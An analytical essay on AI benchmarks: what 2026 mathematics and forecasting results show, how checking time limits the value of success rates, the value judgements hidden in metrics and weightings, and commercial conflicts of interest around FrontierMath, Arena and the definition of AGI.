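AI has produced many other results in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past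 decade, so AI was not mostly resolving problems that a single counterexample could settle.

In mathematics, higher scores went with real discoveries. Models saturated FrontierMath's hardest level in September 2026, and famous problems began to be solved at an unprecedented rate that same year. Someone who had dismissed the scores as memorisation or practice would not have expected those solutions.

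The count is much weaker evidence of reliability, because it includes the problems that AI helped to solve but not the failed attempts. A failed attempt at an open problem uses up only computing time, so a system can be wrong nearly always and still produce an important result. Famous conjectures are also unusually clear tasks, with an exact statement and an agreed standard of success, while most of the work Epoch's staff do has neither.

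Forecasting contests test judgement about messier situations, and their answers can't leak either, because the events haven't happened yet. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the contest, which is open to both people and machines. Winning is only partial evidence of skill, because the best of many entries will usually have been lucky as well as good.

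A team comparison depends less on one entrant's luck. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small in the spring, and 20 points a year before that. Two close results in a row make it unlikely that the bots were just lucky in the summer. Still, the questions in such contests have definite answers that eventually become known, and predicting an event is different from deciding what to do about it.

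Models that solve such hard problems can still fail at easier ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier models "jagged" because they perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. This pattern may be changing. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weak spots of Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder for users to notice.

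### How a good score can save no time

A model can prove famous theorems but fail to draw up an acceptable research plan, so it can do well on one accurate test and badly on another. Scores depend partly on which tasks the test makers choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall on it, although they call the model bad at software engineering. On Epoch's office tasks, the same model is well behind Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer needs to know which set of tasks is more like the work the model will do.

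Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. It proposes a list of more than 60 tasks that make up AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. When a benchmark score rises, the list would show which parts of the job the improvement covers. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% suggest that an average for "AI research" can hide large differences.

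A benchmark also usually puts everything the model needs in the question or in attached files, but the developers in METR's first trial had years of knowledge about their projects, much of which nobody had written down. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham studied benchmarks of economic value in February 2026. They concluded, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, that progress on these benchmarks will go with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

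How much time a given success rate saves depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person 3 hours. The person gives it to an agent, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is bad. The average time in minutes is

checking time + (1 − success rate) × 180.

The table uses three of the success rates that OpenAI reported.

| Success rate | 15 minutes to check | 60 minutes to check | 120 minutes to check |
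|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 154 | 199 | 259 |
| 46% | 112 | 157 | 217 |
| 79% | 53 | 98 | 158 |

On a task that takes 180 minutes without AI, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves over an hour if checking its work takes 15 minutes, but adds more than half an hour if checking takes two hours. Checking time may partly explain why developers in METR's first trial were slower with tools that did well on programming tests. The formula assumes that people start again after a bad result. In practice they can often repair it, but they also spend time writing instructions.

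The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose the agent fails 21% of the time, the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 40 hours to fix. That adds about 50 minutes to the average task. With a 15-minute check, the agent would still save time, but far less than its score suggests. If each missed failure took 400 hours to fix, using the agent would take longer than doing the work without it.

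A low success rate can be enough when a computer can check the results. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean can check them all without anyone reading the failures. But a person would have to watch the drafts of an animated advertisement to find a good one, and reviewing 300 would be impractical. This helps to explain why AI could transform research mathematics while its best result on freelance projects was still below 16%.

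A low success rate can be expensive when people have to check the results. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on each of the 240 freelance projects, its 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, compared with an average professional fee of $600. The actual cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but neither figure includes the work of finding the 38 good results among the 240.

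So it is not surprising that economic statistics lag behind the scores. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May seven showed no evidence of it. This is weak evidence about what models can do, since firms take time to reorganise and the figures predate the autumn models. The effects may also arrive unevenly. If a model improves from meeting 65% of an employer's requirements to 90%, a person may still have to check everything it produces. A smaller improvement after that can let the employer hand over the whole task, as Epoch found with its charts.

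## Whose values decide what is tested and how it is scored?

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher on GDPx than on Epoch AI's office tasks. Both results can be accurate, because the two tests' makers had different ideas about which work was worth testing. A measure is value-laden if it depends in part on a judgement about what matters. Test makers often make such judgements without noticing.

### Where the judgements enter

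Someone has to choose each of the four benchmark components that Freiesleben and Zezulka list: a problem, a data set, a metric and a leaderboard.

Choosing the problem means choosing a domain. Computer vision researchers made object recognition their standard task, although it is only one part of human vision, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers, describes a 2023 study in which Blagec and colleagues compared clinical benchmarks with the needs clinicians had stated. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the tasks clinicians requested most urgently had no benchmark.

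Test makers then choose the items and the languages. Safety tests are almost entirely in English, according to Eriksson and colleagues, so a model could become safer in English but not in Swahili without its scores showing the difference. Some choices are closer to accidents. "Lena", which became a standard test image in computer vision, came from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, reportedly because someone walked in with a copy when the researchers needed an image. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, complain that benchmark makers often assemble their data through arbitrary processes that miss much of the task they want to measure.

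The metric sets a cost for each kind of error. Suppose model C answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, while model D gets 70 right, gets 5 wrong and declines to answer 25. Plain accuracy puts C ahead by 80 to 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, D leads by 65 to 60. In general, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

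c/(1 + c).

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for no answer, and subtracts c points for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should always guess if c is 0, but if c is 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The makers of a quiz game and the managers of a hospital would reasonably choose different values of c. A benchmark that reports plain accuracy, as MMLU does, sets c at 0.

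When a test has several parts, the weight given to each part affects the overall score. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three skills, and model B scores 70, 70 and 75.

| Weights for the three skills | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 70.0 | 71.7 | B |
| One half, one quarter, one quarter | 75.0 | 71.3 | A |

If the other two skills share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever the skill on which it scored 90 counts for more than about 38% of the total. Equal weighting is a convenient choice when nobody has a reason to prefer another, but a buyer who mainly needs that one skill has reason to give it more weight.

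A test can also give some groups more weight than others without anyone choosing the weights. In a hypothetical speech test, 95% of the recordings come from people with a majority accent and 5% from people with a minority accent. Program X transcribes 92% of the majority's recordings correctly and 60% of the minority's. Program Y transcribes 90% and 88% correctly. Averaged over all the recordings, X scores higher, with 90.4% to Y's 89.9%. If the two groups counted equally, Y would score 89% and X 76%.

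A leaderboard that shows only accuracy gives everything else a weight of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, argue that this has let models that use a lot of energy and are deeply biased reach the top of most leaderboards. Reliability is often missing too. Eriksson and colleagues also describe a study of 24 leading language model benchmarks, in which no more than ten included repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

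### What influential papers say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for the field's priorities in the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded every quality that a sentence presented as desirable.

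They found 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most of the papers (68%) named no social need that the work might serve. Another 17% named one without explaining the connection, and only 4% explained it rigorously. Almost all (98%) mentioned no potential harm, even though some of them dealt with face-swapping or with identifying people in images.

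The papers commonly used words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy, as if no other kind were possible. Most papers also praised efficiency, but only 15% of those valued using few resources. The rest mostly wanted efficiency to build larger models or use more data.

The exact percentages depend on the annotators' judgement. When two people annotated the same paper, they agreed only moderately about which values it contained (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more about which values were most common overall. Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence, so the figures don't describe machine learning research in general. The newest paper is from 2019, and NeurIPS has since introduced an ethics review.

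A paper's omissions don't reliably show what its authors care about. Conference papers are short, and a researcher who cares about justice might see no reason to say so in a paper on matrix algebra. This excuse is weaker for a paper on face-swapping. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the field's dominant values generally help to centralise power, but that is an interpretation of the texts, and counting sentences can't establish what effect the papers had. The study does show that authors writing for their peers felt they had to demonstrate performance but not discuss harm.

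### Where the data sets come from

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the data sets they use, to trace 43,140 uses of data sets in 26,535 papers to the institutions that had introduced the data sets. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of those uses.

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated data set use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that researchers use all data sets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median for a research task was 0.60, which is the value when, for example, a fifth of the data sets get four fifths of the use. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by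 0.113 since 2015, with a smaller rise in language research. For institutions, the coefficient had passed 0.80.

Researchers also borrow data made for other purposes. In at least half of the computer vision tasks, borrowed data sets accounted for 71.9% or more of data set use. The corresponding figure for language tasks was 27.4%. Only 7.5% of image generation papers used data developed for that task. Borrowed data reflects its makers' priorities, so photographs collected to test object recognition may be a poor guide to what a good generated image looks like.

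There are good reasons for some concentration. A shared data set makes results comparable, lets people discover its flaws, and spares poorer laboratories the cost of building their own. Some data, such as medical records, is available to only a few institutions. A dozen institutions could also serve a wide range of interests, so the concentration of data does not prove that it reflects a narrow set of values. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether these institutions steer research towards their own aims.

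The worry has more basis in face recognition, where four of the eight leading data sets, which accounted for about a third of all use, had been funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Microsoft withdrew one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, after a controversy over privacy. The people whose faces are in such a data set may weigh privacy against accuracy quite differently from an organisation that wants to identify them.

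### Accuracy and the rise of deep learning

The choice of metric can also affect which methods a field develops. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They argue that the focus on accuracy helped deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers, displace nearly every other approach.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, several methods competed on fairly even terms because computers and data sets were too small for any one method to be far more accurate than the others. Decision trees were easy to explain, and support vector machines, a method for sorting data into classes, had attractive mathematical guarantees. Many papers included a learning curve, a chart of accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned well from little data looked good on this chart even if another method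 became more accurate with more data.

Over time, tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced these charts. Then graphics processors and huge data sets made it practical to train much larger networks, whose accuracy kept rising as they grew. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989 but about 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Larger networks are harder to explain and use more electricity, but the tables left out both drawbacks. The safest plan for a researcher who needed a record score to publish was to start from the current best network and improve it slightly. After 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while research on other methods stayed about level, so those methods made up a shrinking share of the field.

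*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which tells the same history, adds that deep learning also made reviewers depend more on the benchmarks that rewarded it, because they found large networks hard to understand.

Koch and Peterson themselves say that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because outsiders set its goals and narrowed its evaluation, so this history doesn't show that the field chose wrongly. Benchmarks also helped deep learning gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. The same contests later made it hard for other approaches to compete with neural networks.

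Nobody can say how much was lost through the narrowing. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that we don't know how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty explicitly, would do today if they had received as much money, software and attention as neural networks. A leaderboard can't show this because it compares methods as they are after decades of unequal investment.

### Do benchmarks shape what they measure?

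A review by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission covers about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 (the preprint gives about 100). The researchers group the problems under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak validity, narrow scope, commercial roots and gaming. Their broadest claim is that benchmarks "do not passively describe and measure how things are in the world" but help to shape it, because developers train and adjust their models with the tests in mind.

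There is good evidence that benchmarks influence which abilities developers improve. ImageNet included so many breeds of dog that companies competed to tell them apart, and their programs became good at it. This effect doesn't make the scores false. A school that starts testing mental arithmetic every week will probably get pupils who are better at it, and the tests will measure this correctly, but they won't measure the quality of the whole school. Similarly, developers work hardest on abilities with popular benchmarks, so a chart of those benchmarks will tend to overstate how fast untested abilities are improving.

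Some critics make the stronger claim that measurement partly creates what it measures. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks "shape what models appear to be" and that a prompt is an intervention, not a neutral observation. This argument fits questions about a model's opinions, where a small change of wording can change the answer and the model may have no settled opinion. It fits much less well when a model has to produce a proof that a computer can check.

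The review is a useful catalogue of problems with benchmarks, but it can't show how common they are. It started from well-known criticisms, followed the citations, and kept only papers mainly about the limitations of benchmarks. This method would produce much the same collection whether most benchmarks were bad or only a visible minority were.

### Does "value-laden" mean "not objective"?

The usual argument that test results can be objective, even if values enter every test, is that a question chosen for its importance can still have a factual answer. Doctors study heart attacks because they care about people's lives, but whether a drug prevents heart attacks doesn't depend on how much anyone cares. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose work Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on, argues that values guide which facts are significant enough to look for, even if the facts themselves are neutral.

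The reply works well for the example of models A and B. People who disagree about which skill matters can still agree on all six scores, and on the weight at which one model overtakes the other. "A is better if this skill counts for more than 38%" is true for everybody. But agreement about values doesn't guarantee a good test. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs very accurately but was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%. Everyone involved wanted to find collapsed lungs, but only evidence could show that the program was detecting something else.

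But the reply fails when the answer itself contains a value judgement. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims. They report an observable relationship between things, at least one of which is defined by a judgement about what is good or bad. "Commuting reduces well-being" is an example, because someone has to decide what counts as well-being before measuring it. "Model A is less toxic than model B" is another. Two people could read every output of both models and still disagree about which is less toxic, because only one of them considers a certain joke harmless.

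Researchers often try to avoid value judgements by giving a word a technical definition. For example, they might define a toxic message as one that at least three of five annotators mark as toxic. The count is then a fact, but readers will still understand "toxic" in the ordinary sense, and the definition only moves the judgement to the choice of annotators. "Intelligence" has a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call it a thick concept, one that both describes and praises, like "open-minded".

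Alexandrova argues that mixed claims can still be objective if researchers state the value judgements behind them, check whether those judgements are controversial, and consult the people concerned when they are. This seems right for toxicity. Nearly everyone would call a death threat toxic, so a test made of death threats could be as objective as most measurements, while a test made of borderline jokes could not.

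Values also enter when researchers decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Heather Douglas illustrates this with studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed cancer. Scientists who count doubtful slides as cancerous may cause needless regulation, while those who count them as healthy may put people's lives at risk. Douglas argues that because either choice can be wrong, a responsible scientist has to consider how bad each error would be.

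An evaluator deciding whether to call a medical chatbot safe can use the same formula as a model deciding whether to answer. If approving an unsafe system would be k times as bad as holding back a safe one, the evaluator should approve only when the probability that the system is safe exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 90% if k is 9 and 99% if k is 99, and testing cannot determine which k is right.

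Richard Jeffrey answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956 by saying that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Test makers should follow that advice where they can, by publishing a score with its uncertainty and letting whoever bears the consequences decide whether to use words like "safe". The advice doesn't help with judgements already built into the score. If graders had to pass or fail 50 doubtful answers out of 500, a lenient grader and a strict one could differ by ten percentage points, and a user who sees only the total couldn't undo their choices.

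Samuel Messick treated the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Suppose a clinic buys a skin-diagnosis program because of its high score, and the program then misses cancers on dark skin because the test contained few images of dark skin. For Messick, this harm counts against the validity of relying on the score, since it results from a gap in the test. An employer who uses an accurate test to justify unfair dismissals also causes harm, but that harm does not show that the test measures the wrong thing. Borsboom and his co-authors define validity by what causes the scores and exclude consequences. Their approach has the advantage that nobody can call an accurate thermometer invalid because its reading is unwelcome. But they would still have to investigate the missed cancers, because harmful results often lead people to discover that a test has left something out.

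In practice, the reply most often fails because people drop the condition. "Model A leads if this skill gets half the weight" becomes "Model A is the best" in a headline. The headline is true only for people who accept the weights, but it sounds like a plain fact.

### Handling the choices openly

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, as their main example of a benchmark whose makers state their value judgements. SuperGLUE's makers averaged scores on eight language tasks into a single measure of general progress. HELM's makers instead chose tasks to represent socially important uses, included toxic text detection, reported several metrics for each use, and listed what they had left out.

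A statement of values takes little effort to write and lets outsiders see what to dispute, but it can become a formality. Birhane and colleagues found that papers that mentioned real-world applications usually did so in the introduction and rarely returned to them. A useful statement would have to explain a particular decision, such as why a wrong answer is penalized no more than a refusal.

Reporting the parts of a score separately is more useful, because readers can then apply their own weights. But a test's makers still decide what the parts are, and many readers want a single ranking. HELM accepts that a single number is sometimes appropriate because it simplifies decisions. A leaderboard could meet both needs by showing an overall score and the range of weights for which the leader stays first. For models A and B, this would take one line and would show whether the lead holds under almost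 any weights or depends on a particular choice.

For questions about opinions, Johnson proposes reporting a distribution instead of a verdict. Johnson's World Values Benchmark compares a model's answers with the answers people in many countries gave to the World Values Survey. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. The comparison shows whose views a model resembles without anyone having to decide whose views are correct. Developers still have to decide how the model ought to answer.

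Involving affected people in the design would give them a say in which domains are tested, a choice the other proposals leave to the makers. This could change the choice considerably, since Blagec's comparison found that clinicians had urgent tasks nobody was testing. Koch and colleagues also recommend paying people at poorer institutions to create high-quality data sets, because encouraging everyone to make more data may only produce more from the same few places.

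Consultation takes time. FrontierMath's hardest level lasted only 14 months, so a committee that debated every item might finish after the test was obsolete. It would be more practical to consult people about their needs, which change slowly, and let specialists write the items. The people consulted will also disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators in one country and 30% in another find a message offensive. If a test maker pools their votes and takes the majority, the result will follow the majority in the country with more annotators. Publishing a separate score for each country would avoid this, but make the results table longer.

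Affected people can't settle the factual questions by saying what they care about. Clinicians can tell a test maker that they need help detecting collapsed lungs, but someone still has to run an experiment to show whether a program is detecting the collapsed lung or the chest drain used to treat it.

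## How do commercial interests shape the tests?

A developer can show a record score to customers, investors, potential recruits and journalists. In an episode description for its Equity podcast, TechCrunch credits Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, with "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". Evaluators have a commercial stake too, because they can sell private testing to developers, and a famous public ranking helps advertise it.

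### What a high score buys

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 academics, product developers and policy workers in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks at work. All used scores to compare models, but few outside academia would make an important decision on scores alone.

Bad scores tended to matter more than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a good result rarely settled whether to launch a product. In academia, a higher score could be enough by itself, and one team leader said a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. The only venture capitalist in the group found scores unhelpful for picking young companies because "public benchmarking has become like propaganda".

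The researchers labelled 10 passages in the transcripts as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing some influence and only 2 as describing none. People may not like to admit that an advertised number swayed them. The sample was also small and partly recruited through referrals, and both models and buyers have changed a lot since 2024.

A score can be valuable to a developer even if no customer buys on the score alone. Suppose a firm shortlists the five highest-ranked of 20 models and tries each on its own work. A developer gains a chance at the contract by moving from sixth place to fifth, but nothing by moving from third to second. When scores are close together, a few points can therefore be worth a lot of money.

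### Funding, writing and publishing

A company can influence what the public learns from a test by funding it, writing it, or choosing which results to publish. Even a funder that writes none of the questions may get to see them or control what the test's makers disclose.

A company that writes its own test decides which abilities it measures. OpenAI had a good reason to fill GDPval mostly with office documents, since much paid work consists of producing them. But a company that sells a document-writing assistant is more likely to think of that reason than one that sells animation software.

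A company can make its model look better by choosing which results to publish, even if it has no control over the tests. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model wins five of ten tests. If each company advertises only its wins, both advertisements are accurate and both models appear to be the best. When OpenAI left GDPval out of its results for GPT-6 Astra, it may have thought the test was no longer informative, or it may have been disappointed by the score, and outsiders can't tell which.

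### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of them, while the next-best model had solved 2%. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Neither organisation had publicly disclosed OpenAI's involvement before 20 December.

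In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the people who worked on the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email, so that the questions wouldn't leak to AI companies, but OpenAI already had most of the questions and answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finishing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch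 and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the forum post and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch was responsible for part of the secrecy. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch had told some mathematicians about the funding but not others.

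Besiroglu also reported a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Several commenters wanted it in writing. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI denied using the data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently. Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging "muddled" and suspected that this was deliberate.

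### What the FrontierMath scores showed

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%. Headlines such as that of Crouse (2025), *OpenAI's o3*, contrasted this with the 25% from December. But OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI as saying at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The public model used less computing power, and Epoch tested it on a newer version of the problems, probably with a different set-up.

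A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives its score as 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch's. These gaps suggest that a company can make a model look much stronger by publicising the result from its most favourable set-up. They are poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

A more direct check is to compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on problems whose solutions it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 model. The last row of the table combines them.

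| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| All | about 49% of 265 | about 45% of 73 |

If the model had memorised the solutions, it should have done much better on the problems in the middle column. It did somewhat better on them in the easier tiers and worse in the hardest one, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

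This is reassuring but not conclusive. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +25 points, so a considerable advantage is still possible. OpenAI also had the 53 questions in those tiers whose solutions were withheld, and could have paid someone to solve them. Results from 2026 also can't settle what happened with o3 in 2024. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but the public had to trust the company's own report of the first o3 score.

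Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. The disclosure lets readers take the conflict of interest into account, but it doesn't give other developers the same access.

### Arena becomes a business

The founders of Chatbot Arena turned their Berkeley research project into a company, LMArena, which admitted at the time that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluation. It announced $100 million in seed funding in May 2025. In September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, for model developers and other businesses. LMArena says customers get a detailed analysis of how users judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and agreed delivery dates.

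By January 2026 the service's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and investors valued the company at $1.7 billion. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million in June. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they ran fewer tests. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026), which is 31 times its annualised revenue in June.

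Investors are presumably betting on Arena's authority as well as its current sales. The venture capital firm a16z, one of its backers, hopes "Arena-tested" will become like the Good Housekeeping seal, an American magazine's mark of approval for household products. In its October announcement, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect.

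Arena's customers include companies it ranks. The TechCrunch podcast asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. Sacra, an investment research firm, infers from how fast Arena's revenue grew that most of it initially came from a few leading AI developers and large businesses. If so, losing one big customer could hurt Arena financially. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies whose bonds they rate usually pay for the ratings.

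When Arena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method with "no preferential treatment", and to keep the public leaderboard free. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, contain some real safeguards. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will release the score. As Arena had promised its critics, the rules also now state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants before release.

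Arena still doesn't require developers to disclose how many model variants they tried, and developers can withdraw an unreleased model before it has a stable score. They also still receive conversation data from their private tests.

There is no public evidence that paying Arena has changed a model's rank. This is only weakly reassuring, because the most detailed outside study, by Singh and colleagues, came out in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. A proper test would need a list of customers and the dates they started paying. Researchers could then check whether a company's models rose on Arena after it became a customer, but not on leaderboards it didn't pay.

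Payment could also affect the ranking without anyone tampering with votes. If a developer learns from the paid analysis that users dislike its long answers, it can train its next model to be brief. Users will prefer the new model, and its higher rank will be accurate. But some of the gain will come from knowing Arena's voters better than rivals do, an advantage that developers who can't afford the analysis won't have. Arena says it offers flexible pricing to non-profit groups and makers of open-weight models, which would reduce the problem.

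Arena has competitors, which could keep evaluators honest. Scale AI, which sells labelled data for training AI, launched a rival ranking in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Sacra estimates that another rival, Design Arena, reached $60 million in annualised revenue by July 2026, mostly from leading AI developers. But competition could also make things worse, because a developer unhappy with one ranking can advertise another and take its business there.

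### Putting a definition of AGI in a contract

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in how artificial general intelligence (AGI) was defined. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's original licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a later declaration.

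The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to estimate than general intelligence, and OpenAI could not meet this standard by training for a benchmark. But profit also depends on prices, costs and competition, so a modest system with no competitors might qualify before a far more capable one whose rivals offered something just as good for free.

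In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the final decision away from the company with the most to gain from an early declaration, but the announcement didn't specify what evidence the panel would use. The experts would have faced the same disagreements that divide the researchers who define AGI, about which domains to include and how to weight them. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, which meant that much less money depended on the definition of AGI.

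### Why good tests are hard to pay for

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good tests wear out and that the market spends too little on replacing them. In their model, the validity of a benchmark is the sum over its items of

weight × φ(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is highest when an item's difficulty matches the best models' ability, because items that every model passes or every model fails don't distinguish between them. Exposure measures, from 0 to 1, how much an item has leaked or how much developers have trained for it. As models improve, easy items no longer distinguish between them, so the test makers need harder items. Few experts can write these, so Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of each new item rises faster and faster.

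A public benchmark also benefits many people who never pay for it, including regulators, customers and rival developers. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on a test creates benefits worth 4√*x* million dollars to society as a whole. Society gains most, after costs, if someone spends $4 million. A company that captures half of the benefits profits most by spending $1 million, and one that captures a tenth profits most by spending only $40,000.

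FrontierMath fits this account fairly well. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job adverts that the test cost between $400,000 and $2 million, a small sum for a measure now quoted across the field. Yet Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Academics also have little incentive to build such tests. One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that conferences tend to reject papers that present a new benchmark without a new method, so making one is a poor use of a doctoral student's time.

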